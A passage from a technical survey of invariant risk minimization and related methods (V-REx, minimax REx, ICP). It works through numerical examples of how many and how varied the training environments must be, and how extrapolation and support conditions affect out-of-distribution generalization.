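Weighting can even do harm when the model is well specified. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large set of well-specified problems, unweighted maximum likelihood has the best achievable error rate and needs less data than the weighted version. The guarantee for the weighted version also requires a limit on how large the weights can get. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that capping the largest weights can speed up convergence if the user chooses the cap well.

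Importance weighting also requires inputs from the test environment, which invariance penalties are meant to do without, and it produces a separate model for each test environment. It may have little effect on deep networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes.

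Methods for stable prediction use no test inputs. They weight the training data to make the inputs independent of one another, so that a model can't use an irrelevant input to make up for terms it lacks. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, Y = X², and S is a second input with no effect on Y. In one environment, S = 1 in 80% of cases with X = 0 or 2 and in 20% of cases with X = 1. In another, these percentages are swapped. A linear regression of Y on X and S then gives S a coefficient of +0.56 in the first environment and −0.56 in the second, because S is correlated with the part of Y that a linear function of X can't fit.

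Weights that make S independent of X reduce this coefficient to zero in both environments. Removing only the correlation would not be enough, because X and S are already uncorrelated here. The weights reduce the effective sample size by a third and require every combination of X and S to occur in the data. They don't stabilize the slope on X, which still depends on where X lies.

### Tests that compare conditional distributions

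Another remedy is to test whether P(Y|X) itself is the same across environments, rather than comparing fitted coefficients. Patel represents each environment's P(Y|X) by the averages, given X, of enough functions of Y to determine the whole distribution, and measures how much these averages differ between environments. If the only function is Y itself, the criterion reduces to IRM's condition under squared error. With the full set of functions, it matches nonlinear ICP's criterion, provided the environments share the same support.

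The criterion needs no model of how Y depends on X, but testing it on real samples requires one. Patel compared several tests on simulated data with five environments and 2,000 samples. The middle columns of the table show how often each test wrongly rejected the true causes, which should happen 5% of the time. They cover linear relationships, nonlinear ones that keep rising or falling, and ones that level off. The last column shows how often each test detected a variable caused by Y when Patel added one to the set of true causes.

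| Test | Linear | Monotone | Levelling off | Added effect detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, comparing cases with similar predictions | 49% | 50% | 24% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Flexible model, comparing all cases | 6% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| Flexible model, comparing cases with similar inputs | 7% | 6% | 9% | 28% |

The first test fails because cases with similar predictions can have different inputs, so the model's errors still differ between environments. The generalised covariance measure has to predict the environment from the inputs. After strong interventions, the inputs almost determine the environment, and the estimate becomes unreliable. Comparing only cases with similar inputs, as in the last row, brings the false rejection rate closer to 5% when the relationship levels off, but the test then misses most of the added effects.

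Flexible methods also need more data. Patel searched for four causes among 1,000 inputs with nonlinear relationships and measured the overlap between the selected and true causes on a scale from 0 to 1. As the sample size grew from 250 to 2,000, the flexible method's overlap rose from 0.06 to 0.50. Linear ICP's overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.50 even though its model was wrong, and it selected no false causes at the largest size. These figures are rough because each setting had only eight runs, but the flexible method showed no advantage over linear ICP at these sample sizes.

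Some current tests are still sensitive to the model class. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a classification test that fits a model to the pooled data and checks whether the mean residual differs between environments. The same check with a straight line accepts X in the quadratic example, where the residuals have the same distribution in both environments. But if the second environment covers the range from 1 to 3, the mean residuals are 0.15 and −0.15, and with enough data the check rejects X, even though P(Y|X) is still the same in both environments.

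### Whether training data can reveal the difference

Slopes of 1 and 3 could mean that the model is too simple or that the relationship has changed. Buja and colleagues offer a diagnostic for this that works within a single dataset. It refits the regression several times, each time giving more weight to cases near a different value of an input, and plots the resulting coefficient. The plot is flat if the coefficient is well-specified. In data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high.

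Applying the diagnostic to each environment separately can distinguish the two explanations in the quadratic example. If Y = X², the local slope rises from 0 to 2 within the first environment and from 2 to 4 within the second. If the environments had two different linear relationships, the local slope would stay at 1 throughout the first and 3 throughout the second.

Noise makes it harder to tell one curve from two lines, because a curve looks almost straight over a narrow range. If Y has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and each environment has 100 examples, the slopes differ by about eight standard errors, so a single line is clearly wrong. But the curve x² is never more than 1/6 away from the best line in either environment. In a regression that gives each environment its own line, an added x² term is only about two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence for one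 curve over two lines.

A larger sample can show whether the relationship in each environment is straight or curved, but not whether it changed between environments. The two environments share only the point x = 1, where both best-fitting lines equal 5/6. Even if the data followed these lines exactly, they could come from a single relationship with a bend at 1. More generally, when the inputs don't overlap, one function can reproduce any pair of relationships, and only an assumption such as smoothness can rule that function out.

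*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* proposes a measure of concept shift that remains defined when the environments' inputs don't overlap. It pairs inputs from the two environments so that the paired inputs are as close as possible overall, then averages the difference between their label distributions. In the quadratic example, P(Y|X) is the same function in both environments, but the measure gives a concept shift of 2 because paired inputs are 1 apart on average and Y rises between them. The measure can be used to bound a model's error in a new environment, but it can't show whether P(Y|X) changed.

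When the environments' inputs overlap, weighting gives a direct check on whether P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose X ranges from 0 to 2 in both environments, with density (2 − x)/2 in the first and x/2 in the second. The best lines for Y = X² have slopes of 1.6 and 2.4. Weighting both environments to a common density proportional to x(2 − x), which is highest where both have plenty of data, makes both slopes 2 but reduces the effective sample size by a third. If the slopes still differed by more than sampling error after weighting, P(Y|X) must have changed. Equal slopes are weaker evidence that it stayed the same, since two different relationships can have the same best line.

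This check can't show why P(Y|X) changed. In the example of the mismeasured cause, the two environments would look the same if W were a perfectly measured cause whose effect on Y rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the variance of the label noise rose from 1.5 to 1.8. No test on W and Y alone can separate these explanations, whatever the sample size. A second measurement of T with independent error would help, because the covariance of the two measurements equals Var(T), and subtracting that from each measurement's variance gives its error variance.

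## Environments that are too few or too alike (2020–2026)

Comparing environments reveals a spurious feature only if the feature's relationship to the label changes between them. With few environments, or many similar ones, some combination of spurious features can look stable across all the training environments. IRM then does not penalize a predictor that uses this combination, and neither does V-REx if the predictor's risk is equal in every environment.

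### The general-position condition

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for IRM with linear models and squared error. In their setting, Y is a linear function of some hidden variables plus noise ε, which is independent of them. The d inputs in X are mixtures of these hidden variables and others that may be correlated with ε. The guarantee requires the m training environments to be in linear general position, which means that they satisfy two conditions:

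m > d − r + d/r

dim span { Eₑ[XXᵀ]x − Eₑ[Xε] for e = 1, …, m } > d − r, for every nonzero vector x

Here r is the number of independent features in the representation, and Eₑ is the average in environment e. The second condition requires the risk gradients of any wrong predictor to point in more independent directions than the representation discards.

To see why this works, let v be the coefficients of the invariant predictor. A predictor with coefficients v + x has error X·x − ε, so the gradient of its risk is twice the vector in the second condition. IRM's constraint requires that reweighting the r features cannot lower the risk in any environment, so every gradient must lie in the d − r dimensions that the representation discards. If the gradients span more dimensions than that, no predictor with a nonzero x can satisfy the constraint.

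With 100 inputs, the first condition requires more than 52 environments for a representation with 50 features, more than 100 for one with 10, and more than 199 for one with a single feature. IRMv1 is the single-feature case, because its representation is the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two environments also single out X1 in the three-variable model with a changing NY, although the theorem requires four.

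Having many environments doesn't guarantee that they differ enough. For example, two random halves of one dataset can be treated as two environments, but they have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the environments that fail the second condition form a set of measure zero, so an exact failure would be a coincidence, but this doesn't rule out environments that come very close to failing.

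### The Gaussian model

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number of environments that IRM needs in a model of classification. The label y is 1 with a fixed probability η and −1 otherwise. Two groups of normally distributed features depend on it:

- d_c invariant features, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment
- d_e environmental features, with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², which change between environments

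The model's input is an invertible function of all these features, and the model is trained on unlimited data from each environment. The theorems below assume that this function is linear. The optimal invariant predictor is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features.

If m ≤ d_e and the means μₑ are linearly independent, IRM prefers a predictor that uses environmental features. The proof constructs one:

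1. Choose a vector p of length 1 and combine the environmental features z into the single feature p·z. Its mean is y(p·μₑ) and its variance is σₑ².
2. Given this feature, the log-odds of label 1 are 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ² times p·z, plus the constant β₀ = log(η/(1 − η)).
3. The multiplier is the same in every environment if p·μₑ = cσₑ² for some constant c. This gives m linear equations for the d_e entries of p, and they have a solution because the means are linearly independent.
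4. A representation that keeps the invariant features and p·z therefore passes IRM's constraint. It contains more information about the label than the invariant features alone, so its risk is lower.

When m > d_e, the equations generally contradict one another. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that every linear representation that passes with a nonzero classifier then ignores the environmental features, except when the means or variances line up in special ways. The optimal invariant predictor is thus IRM's solution if and only if m > d_e.

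They tested this with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental ones almost 100%. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed badly when the environmental correlations were reversed at test time. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. General position would have required more than nine environments for the ideal three-feature representation. Training was unstable, though, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

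The shortcut can be much stronger than the invariant features. Let s = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c be the strength of the invariant features, and let c be the largest constant for which step 3 has a solution of length 1. Theorem 5.3 says that if m ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, some predictor passes IRM's constraint using environmental features only. It makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

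σₑc > s and 2σₑc·s ≥ |β₀|

The second condition always holds when the two labels are equally common. The first depends on how the means are arranged. In simulations with unit variances, σₑc was close to √(d_e − m), while a typical value of s was √d_c. The shortcut therefore kept its advantage until m reached roughly d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental features (d_e) and 10 invariant features (d_c), m would have to reach about 90 environments.

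Rosenfeld and colleagues extend both results to V-REx. If σₑ² is the same in every environment, so is the distribution of p·z given the label. A predictor that uses p·z then has the same risk in every environment, and a lower V-REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor at every penalty weight. If the variances differ, solving p·μₑ = cσₑ instead gives a feature with the same error rate in every environment. This feature beats the optimal invariant predictor if c > s + |β₀|/(2s). Here risk means the error rate, whereas V-REx normally trains on cross-entropy.

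### Two environments and two environmental features

Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1 for label 1, and two environmental features, z, with means (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second. All variances are 1, and the labels are equally common. Projecting z onto p = (1, 1)/√2 gives a mean of 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sign of p·z has an error of 0.2%, against 15.9% for one that uses the invariant feature. If the environmental means change to (−3, −1) at test time, the mean of p·z becomes −2.83 and the error rises to 99.8%.

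IRM's actual solution combines p·z with the invariant feature, which lowers the training error to 0.1%, but the test error is still 99.0%. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments learns the same predictor. The remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, has mean 1.41 for label 1 in one environment and −1.41 in the other, so it carries no information about the label in the pooled data.

The label and p·z have the same joint distribution in both environments, so all five quantities that an invariance method might compare are also the same in both. Nothing in the training data distinguishes p·z from a truly invariant feature, so a different penalty on the representation or the risk would not help.

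With unequal variances, IRM and V-REx lead to different shortcuts. If the environmental variance in the second environment is 2, IRM accepts the direction (1, 5)/√26, which has error rates of 5.8% and 1.3% in the two environments. The direction proportional to (1, 2.04) has an error rate of 1.3% in both, so it passes a test for equal error rates.

### A third environment that adds almost nothing

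If we add a third environment with means (2.01, 2.00) and unit variances, the three means do not lie on one line, so no direction gives the same value for all three. With three environments and two environmental features, IRM's exact constraint rejects every environmental feature. But the change is hard to detect, because p·z has mean 2.836 in the third environment and 2.828 in the other two.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, distinguish two measures of how much environments differ. The separation γ is the largest difference between environments in the mean of any one spurious feature. Directional richness measures variation in the direction where the means vary least. It is the smallest eigenvalue of

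F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

With only the original two environments, γ is 2 and the richness is 0, because the means do not vary along p. The table compares three choices of the third environment. Its last two columns give the penalty weight at which the invariant feature's penalised cross-entropy loss falls below that of p·z. The weight needed in practice is at least this high, because other predictors may have a lower loss than either.

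| Means in third environment | γ | Richness | Error of p·z there | IRMv1 weight | V-REx weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.01, 2.00) | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.3 billion | 230 million |
| (2.10, 2.00) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 19 million | 2.8 million |
| (1.00, 1.00) | 2 | 4 | 7.9% | 34 | 64 |

All three rows have the same number of environments and the same γ, yet the required weights differ by a factor of millions. The penalties shrink quickly because they square small differences. When the third mean moves a distance δ off the line through the other two, the IRMv1 gradient in that environment and the difference in risk that V-REx measures are both roughly proportional to δ, so the penalties are roughly proportional to δ². Using the shortcut still lowers the risk by about 0.35 in each environment. In this example the penalty is also small because p·z classifies nearly every case correctly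 and with confidence, so few cases contribute to the gradient.

A larger weight doesn't solve the problem if data are limited. For the means (2.01, 2.00), the gradient in the third environment is about −0.00003, and distinguishing it from zero by two standard errors would take about 57 million examples. Comparing the mean of p·z directly would take about 160,000 examples per environment, if someone already knew which direction to check.

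*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows how small errors of this kind affect a strong penalty. In a two-bit version of Colored MNIST with three environments, the exact constraints select the shape rule. Changing the label and colour error rates by up to half a percentage point, to imitate sampling error, left the all-zero predictor as the only one that satisfied the exact scalar constraint. The penalty weight must therefore grow with the amount of data, but not too fast.

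Zhou and colleagues derive how much data is needed when the spurious means depend on the label. With k invariant dimensions out of d, recovery becomes possible at a number of examples per environment proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), so halving γ quadruples the number needed. This result holds only if the richness is at least comparable to γ², which is not the case in the first two rows of the table. They also show, under a hardness assumption, that enough variation doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. They construct problems, some with only two environments, that an exhaustive search can solve but no efficient algorithm can.

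### What a small range of environments can identify

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST, which can seem inconsistent with the counts above. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* explains when a small range of environments can suffice. It describes a family of environments by a parameter θ, such as the proportion of images whose colours are swapped, and examines whether every predictor that is invariant over the training values of θ is invariant over all values of θ.

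The paper shows that continuity is not enough by constructing a continuous family of environments, indexed by θ between 0 and 1, in which training on every value below 1/4 still allows predictors that are not invariant at higher values. For example, the relationship between a feature and the label might stay constant up to θ = 1/4 and change only after that.

However, almost any two environments identify all the predictors that satisfy full IRM if the inputs and labels have finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function can't be constant over one interval and then start to change. A finite set of inputs allows only finitely many groupings into representation values, and for each unstable grouping, the pairs of environments that happen to agree have measure zero. The Gaussian model has infinitely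 many directions, so one can always choose p to fit the given environments.

The paper's proof for the scalar condition behind IRMv1 requires a set of training environments with positive measure, such as a whole interval of θ. It also requires this for full IRM when the inputs can take infinitely many values.

These results concern exact distributions, so they don't rule out the penalty shrinking as the environments become more alike. Suppose the two Colored MNIST training sets swapped the colours of 10% and 11% of images instead of 10% and 20%. The IRMv1 penalty on the colour rule that best fits the pooled data would fall from 0.015 to 0.00023. The penalty weight at which the shape rule has a lower penalised loss than this colour rule would rise from about 19 to about 2,000.

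More environments from the same range may not help IRMv1 at all. In another example from the paper, shape matches the label in 90% of cases, and the training sets swap the colours of 20% and 25% of images. IRMv1's scalar condition accepts both the shape rule and a predictor that also uses colour. The predictor that uses colour has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 chooses it. When colours are swapped in 90% of cases, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. Adding any number of environments with swap rates below 28% does not change IRMv1's choice.

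### Needing fewer environments

In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than environmental features "seems unachievable in practice". They suggested that a number proportional to log d_e might be enough under the right assumptions. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, proved this for a variant of the Gaussian model. Their algorithm matches feature distributions across environments and generalizes with high probability after a logarithmic number of environments, while ERM and IRM still need a number that grows linearly. Matching doesn't help in the example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), because p·z already has the same distribution given the label in both environments. The improvement therefore depends on environments that differ in more informative ways.

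Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, aim instead for a predictor whose error stays below a threshold τ in most new environments drawn from the same population as the training ones. The number of training environments required depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however one divides it into two groups, some available predictor has error above τ on one group and below τ − α on the other, where α is a safety margin.

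If all the environments are similar enough, this dimension is 1. Similarity helps with this goal, because a predictor that works in the training environments will also work in others like them, but it makes it harder to find features that would survive a reversal such as (−3, −1), which the population may never contain.

### Experiments that vary the difference

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, separated the effect of adding environments from the effect of making them more varied. They simulated ten inputs, one to three of which caused Y, while the rest were spurious. A second environment was identical to the first, and a third reversed the sign of every spurious relationship. Their Bayesian method recovered the causes more often with 25 examples from each of the three environments than with 50 from each of the two identical ones, despite having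 fewer examples in total. With only one cause, the method did poorly on the identical environments at every sample size.

In a further simulation with 2 to 10 environments, the tested invariance methods, including ICP, performed better when there were more environments and when the environments differed more. This result agrees with a theorem by Wu and colleagues that the probabilities in their Bayesian method concentrate faster on the right set of inputs when environments differ more.

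Evidence from Colored MNIST is harder to interpret. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) compared training on sets with colours swapped in 10% and 20% of images to training on sets with 10% and 50% swapped. The table gives accuracy on a test set with 90% swapped.

| Method | Training on 10% and 20% | Training on 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
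| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |

Zheng and Teng attribute the improvement to the larger shift. But the change also lowered the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%, below the 75% agreement between shape and label. ERM ignores environments, so it improved because colour was a weaker signal in the pooled data. Comparing the other methods with ERM is more informative. IRM went from 13 points behind ERM to 8 points ahead, while V-REx performed almost the same as ERM in both cases.

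Their regression example, a version of the three-variable model, has the same problem. ERM gives the cause a fraction C/(B + C) of its true coefficient, where B and C are the variances of NY and N2. With B = 1, this fraction averages 0.90 over thirty environments with C from 1 to 30, compared with 0.64 over three environments with C from 1 to 3. But a single environment with C = 30 would give 0.97 without any shift.

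### Environments that share no inputs

Environments can also differ too much. If the environments share no representation values, IRM cannot compare how the same value predicts the label in each. Suppose the first Colored MNIST training set uses red and green and swaps 20% of the colours, while the second uses blue and yellow and swaps 10%. A predictor based on colour can assign each colour's usual label a probability of 0.8 for red and green images and 0.9 for blue and yellow ones. This predictor is optimal in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint and has no IRMv1 penalty.

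V-REx can also accept a predictor based on colour. This predictor's risks are 0.50 and 0.33, but making its blue and yellow predictions less confident raises the second risk to 0.50, so the two are equal and still lower than the shape rule's 0.56. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that a nonlinear counterexample by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which behaves like ERM far from the training data, also relies on environments that barely overlap.

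With a linear model, environments can be compared even if they share no inputs, because the same coefficients must fit all of them. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that IRM recovers the ideal linear predictor from environments in linear general position, even when their inputs have a bounded range. This works only if the relationship is linear, unlike Y = X² in the previous section.

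## Test conditions outside the training range (2020–2026)

Even when training environments expose every spurious feature, a test environment can go beyond them in three ways. A change seen across the training environments can be larger in the test environment, as in Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Something that stayed fixed in training can change, such as how often each digit occurs. The test data can also contain inputs that never occurred in training, such as blue digits. Extrapolating the training risks can protect a model against larger changes of the same kind, but new kinds of change and new inputs require further assumptions.

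### Larger changes of the same kind

Krueger and colleagues also developed minimax REx, which applies negative weights directly instead of penalizing the variance of the risks. It minimizes the largest weighted sum of the m training risks. The weights λₑ must add up to 1, and none may fall below a chosen limit λ_min:

max Σₑ λₑRₑ(θ) = (1 − mλ_min) · maxₑ Rₑ(θ) + λ_min · Σₑ Rₑ(θ)

The right-hand side follows because the sum is largest when every environment except the one with the highest risk gets the lowest allowed weight. When λ_min = 0, the objective is the highest training risk, as in group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). A negative λ_min adds imagined environments outside the range of the training data.

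A risk is an average over a distribution, so a weighted sum of risks equals the risk under the same weighted sum of distributions. The Colored MNIST test environment is exactly 8 times the first training environment minus 7 times the second. The colour agreement works out as 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, and nothing else differs between the environments. For every predictor, therefore,

R_test = 8R₁ − 7R₂

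If the training risks are equal, the test risk equals them. A predictor that uses only colour has training errors of 0.2 and 0.1, so its test error is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

The extrapolation does not have to reach the test environment. The table shows what minimax REx selects if the model's only inputs are shape and colour and it is trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data. The second column gives the colour agreement in the imagined environment farthest toward the test set.

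| λ_min | Colour agreement | Test error | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 1.17 |
| −1 | 70% | 25% | 0.89 |
| −3 | 50% | 25% | 0.56 |
| −7 | 10% | 25% | 0.56 |

At −1, shape already outweighs colour in the model's decisions, but colour still affects its confidence. At −3, the imagined environments include one where colour carries no information. The shape rule has the lowest possible risk there and the same risk in every environment, so extrapolating further changes nothing.

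Krueger and colleagues trained one network with minimax REx, which scored 72.4% in training and 66.1% at test, and another with group DRO, which scored 88.9% and 22.3%. They took their settings from Arjovsky and colleagues. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose the IRMv1 settings. The results therefore show that suitable settings exist, but not that someone could find them without test data.

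With two environments, minimax REx minimizes the average risk plus (½ − λ_min) times the absolute difference between the risks. This penalty can make the risks exactly equal at a finite weight, which the variance penalty in V-REx generally cannot do. V-REx still did better on Colored MNIST, perhaps because its gradient changes more smoothly.

Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. With 25,000 images per training set, an estimated error rate of 25% has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. The estimate of 8R₁ − 7R₂ has a standard error of 2.9 points, nearly eleven times as large.

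### Why some combinations have negative probabilities

Subtracting one distribution from another can produce negative probabilities. With weights 8 and −7, this happens for any kind of example that is more than 8/7 (about 1.143) times as common in the second environment as in the first. In Colored MNIST, images whose colour matches the label are 1.125 times as common in the second environment, so this combination is still a valid distribution. With weights 10 and −9, the colour agreement would be −10%.

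If minimax REx allows the weights 8 and −7, it also allows −7 and 8. The second pair gives an imagined environment where colour agrees with the label 160% of the time and disagrees −60% of the time. This does no harm in Colored MNIST, because the shape rule has the same risk in that environment as in any other.

The same lower limit on the environment weights can suit one input but not another. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, two independent inputs take the values 0 and 1. The first equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, giving four training environments, one for each pair of probabilities. If the lower limit λ_min is −½, the most extreme weights are 2.5, −½, −½ and −½. These weights can raise the first probability to 0.8, but they also raise the second to 1.7, which is not a valid probability.

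Negative probabilities can make optimization harder. Raising the loss on an example with negative weight lowers the extrapolated risk, so this risk may not be convex even when every training risk is. Krueger and colleagues leave open how this affects the solutions found in training.

### Changes that training never showed

The two Colored MNIST training environments contain the same mixture of digits, so every weighted combination of them does too. A test set with a different mixture lies outside their span, so equal training risks guarantee nothing about the risk on that test set.

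Suppose a model ignores colour and reads every digit correctly, except that it mistakes half of the 8s for 3s. Its error is 50% on 8s and 25% on the other digits, where only the random label flips cause errors. If a tenth of the images in each training environment are 8s, its error is 27.5% in both, so V-REx applies no penalty. In a test set where half the images are 8s, its error is 37.5%.

Varying the digits in training helps only if they vary separately from colour. With m training environments, the combinations extend in at most m − 1 independent directions. Suppose 8s make up 10% of the first environment and 20% of the second, while colour agreement rises from 80% to 90% as before. In the combination that lowers colour agreement to 10%, 8s would make up −60% of the digits. A test set with 10% colour agreement and an ordinary share of 8s is therefore no longer in the span.

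In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) similarly require, for their own variants of IRM, that the expanded set of training environments contain every possible test environment. They suggest expanding the set to its linear span, and write that a model trained on grass and desert scenes might then learn about a mixture of the two, or even a forest. But a weighted combination of grass and desert images contains no forest images. Reaching a forest would require the additional assumption that environments are described by features in which a forest is a linear combination of grass and desert.

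Hidden variables can make a new kind of change impossible to prepare for, even when every test input also occurs in training. The following example simplifies one from Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*:

X = A + NX + H/σ

Y = X + NY + H/σ

A is an observed variable, NX and NY are independent noise with variance 1, and H is a hidden variable with standard deviation σ. In training, H/σ has variance 1 for every σ, so the data contain no information about σ. At test, an intervention sets X equal to H, so Y = X + NY + X/σ and the best coefficient on X becomes 1 + 1/σ.

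When σ = 1, the best predictor is 2X, with risk 1, but its risk rises to 82 when σ = 10. The causal predictor X has risk 2 in both cases, so it is safe but not optimal. Christiansen and colleagues prove that in their version, for any other coefficient, some model that fits the training data equally well makes the test risk arbitrarily large.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

Every weighted combination of the training environments gives probability zero to an input that occurs in none of them, so extrapolating risks can't prepare a model for new inputs. Suppose a heater's settings range from 0 to 5 in training, and each step raises the room temperature by one degree. At setting 9, the temperature would be 9 degrees above its starting point if the trend continues, but only 5 degrees above it if the heater reaches its maximum output at setting 5. Both possibilities fit the training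 data equally well. A prediction of 7 degrees has a squared error of 4 in either case, and any other prediction does worse in one of them.

Christiansen and colleagues turn this into a general condition on the model class: any two functions in the class that agree on all training inputs must agree everywhere. They prove that this condition is sufficient if two other requirements hold. First, the training data must determine the causal function on the training inputs. Second, the interventions must not let hidden variables influence X in new ways, as in the example with σ, or at least one intervention must make X independent of the hidden variables. The test distribution can then be arbitrarily far from the training distribution. They also prove that the condition on the functions is necessary if the class is flexible enough.

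Linear functions satisfy the condition if the training inputs vary in every direction. A line measured between 0 and 5 has only one possible value at 9, so assuming a linear relationship takes the place of data about new inputs. Christiansen and colleagues also allow functions that curve within the training range but continue as straight lines beyond it. Their method for this class, NILE, uses an observed variable like A to separate the effect of X from that of hidden causes. The straight-line assumption can be wrong. If Y = X² and the training inputs stop at 2, the straight continuation gives 12 at X = 4 instead of 16. Another option is to add altered copies of the training data, such as rotated or recoloured images, so that fewer test inputs are new.

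**Linear classification.** Linearity gives less protection outside the training range in classification than in regression. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* shows that a guarantee for linear classification needs a support condition, which requires every value of the invariant features that can occur at test to also occur in some training environment. Without this condition, many boundaries may fit training data in which a gap separates the classes.

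For example, suppose the label is 1 when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and all training cases lie close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The rule "label 1 when x₁ is positive" also makes no errors in training, but it is wrong at (1, −2). In a regression with Y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, small variations within the two groups would eventually reveal both coefficients. Label frequencies would also reveal them if the log-odds of label 1 rose linearly with x₁ + x₂, but labels that depend only on the sign of x₁ + x₂ do not.

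Even when the support condition holds, IRM can select a classifier that uses a spurious feature if the invariant features determine the label without error. Let an invariant score s be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let a spurious feature z lie between −1 and 1 in training. The sign of s + z/2 then gives the correct label in every training environment, so no classifier can do better there. If z falls to −3 at test, a case with s = 1 gets the wrong label. The paper's remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry less information. This favours s alone over s + z/2, because s has only two values.

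Rosenfeld and colleagues study a Gaussian model in which the inputs can be any invertible function of the features. They prove that a nonlinear predictor can almost satisfy IRM in this model and still fail at test. The predictor is nearly identical to the optimal invariant predictor on the training data. But if the environmental features' test means are far enough from all their training means, it matches the ERM solution on almost every test case. If the relationship between those features and the label also reverses, its accuracy is close to zero.

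Normally distributed points in many dimensions lie at nearly the same distance from their mean. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, this distance is about 31.6. If the test mean is 20 units from a training mean, test cases lie about 37.4 units from that training mean. A ball of radius 34.5 around the training mean therefore contains nearly all the training cases and almost no test cases. A predictor can use only the invariant features inside such balls and every feature outside them, with little effect on the training penalty.

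### A positive result for IRM

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM can minimize the worst-case risk without assuming that any relationship is linear. They divide the inputs into X1 and X2, and count as possible every environment that has the same P(Y|X1). The distribution of X1 may change in any way, and so may the relationship of X2 to X1 and Y. Their version of IRM requires the whole distribution of Y given the representation to be equal across environments, and allows any continuous representation and classifier. The theorem has four conditions:

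- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible ones.
- The training environments together cover every value of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1.
- Under squared error, P(Y|X1) has a continuous density. Under cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

For squared error, the proof goes as follows:

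1. For every possible environment, there is another with the same X1 and Y in which X2 is pure noise. No predictor does better there than the mean of Y given X1, so this mean minimizes the worst-case risk.
2. Suppose a representation depends on X2. In one possible environment, X2 takes one value when Y lies in a certain range and another value otherwise. A second environment swaps the two values. The same value of the representation then predicts a different Y in each, so the representation is not invariant.
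3. Every invariant representation therefore depends on X1 alone, and the best predictor that IRM can build from one is the mean of Y given X1.

The first two conditions assume that the main difficulties don't arise. As the previous section showed, with two environments and two environmental features, a combination of those features can be invariant in training only, in which case the first condition fails. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that sufficient conditions for it are unknown in their setting. The second condition is easy to satisfy formally but not in practice. A normal distribution covers every number, but only about one value in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. The theorem also doesn't cover IRMv1, because it concerns exact solutions of IRM.

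The result also depends on how wide the set of possible environments is. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes a narrower family in which the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2 in every environment, so both predictors are invariant. The risk, defined as half the mean squared error, is always 0.47 for the first predictor and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the second, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM chooses X2, which has the higher worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem doesn't apply, because their set includes environments that break the relationship between X2 and Y. V-REx would penalize the second predictor but not the first.

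### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

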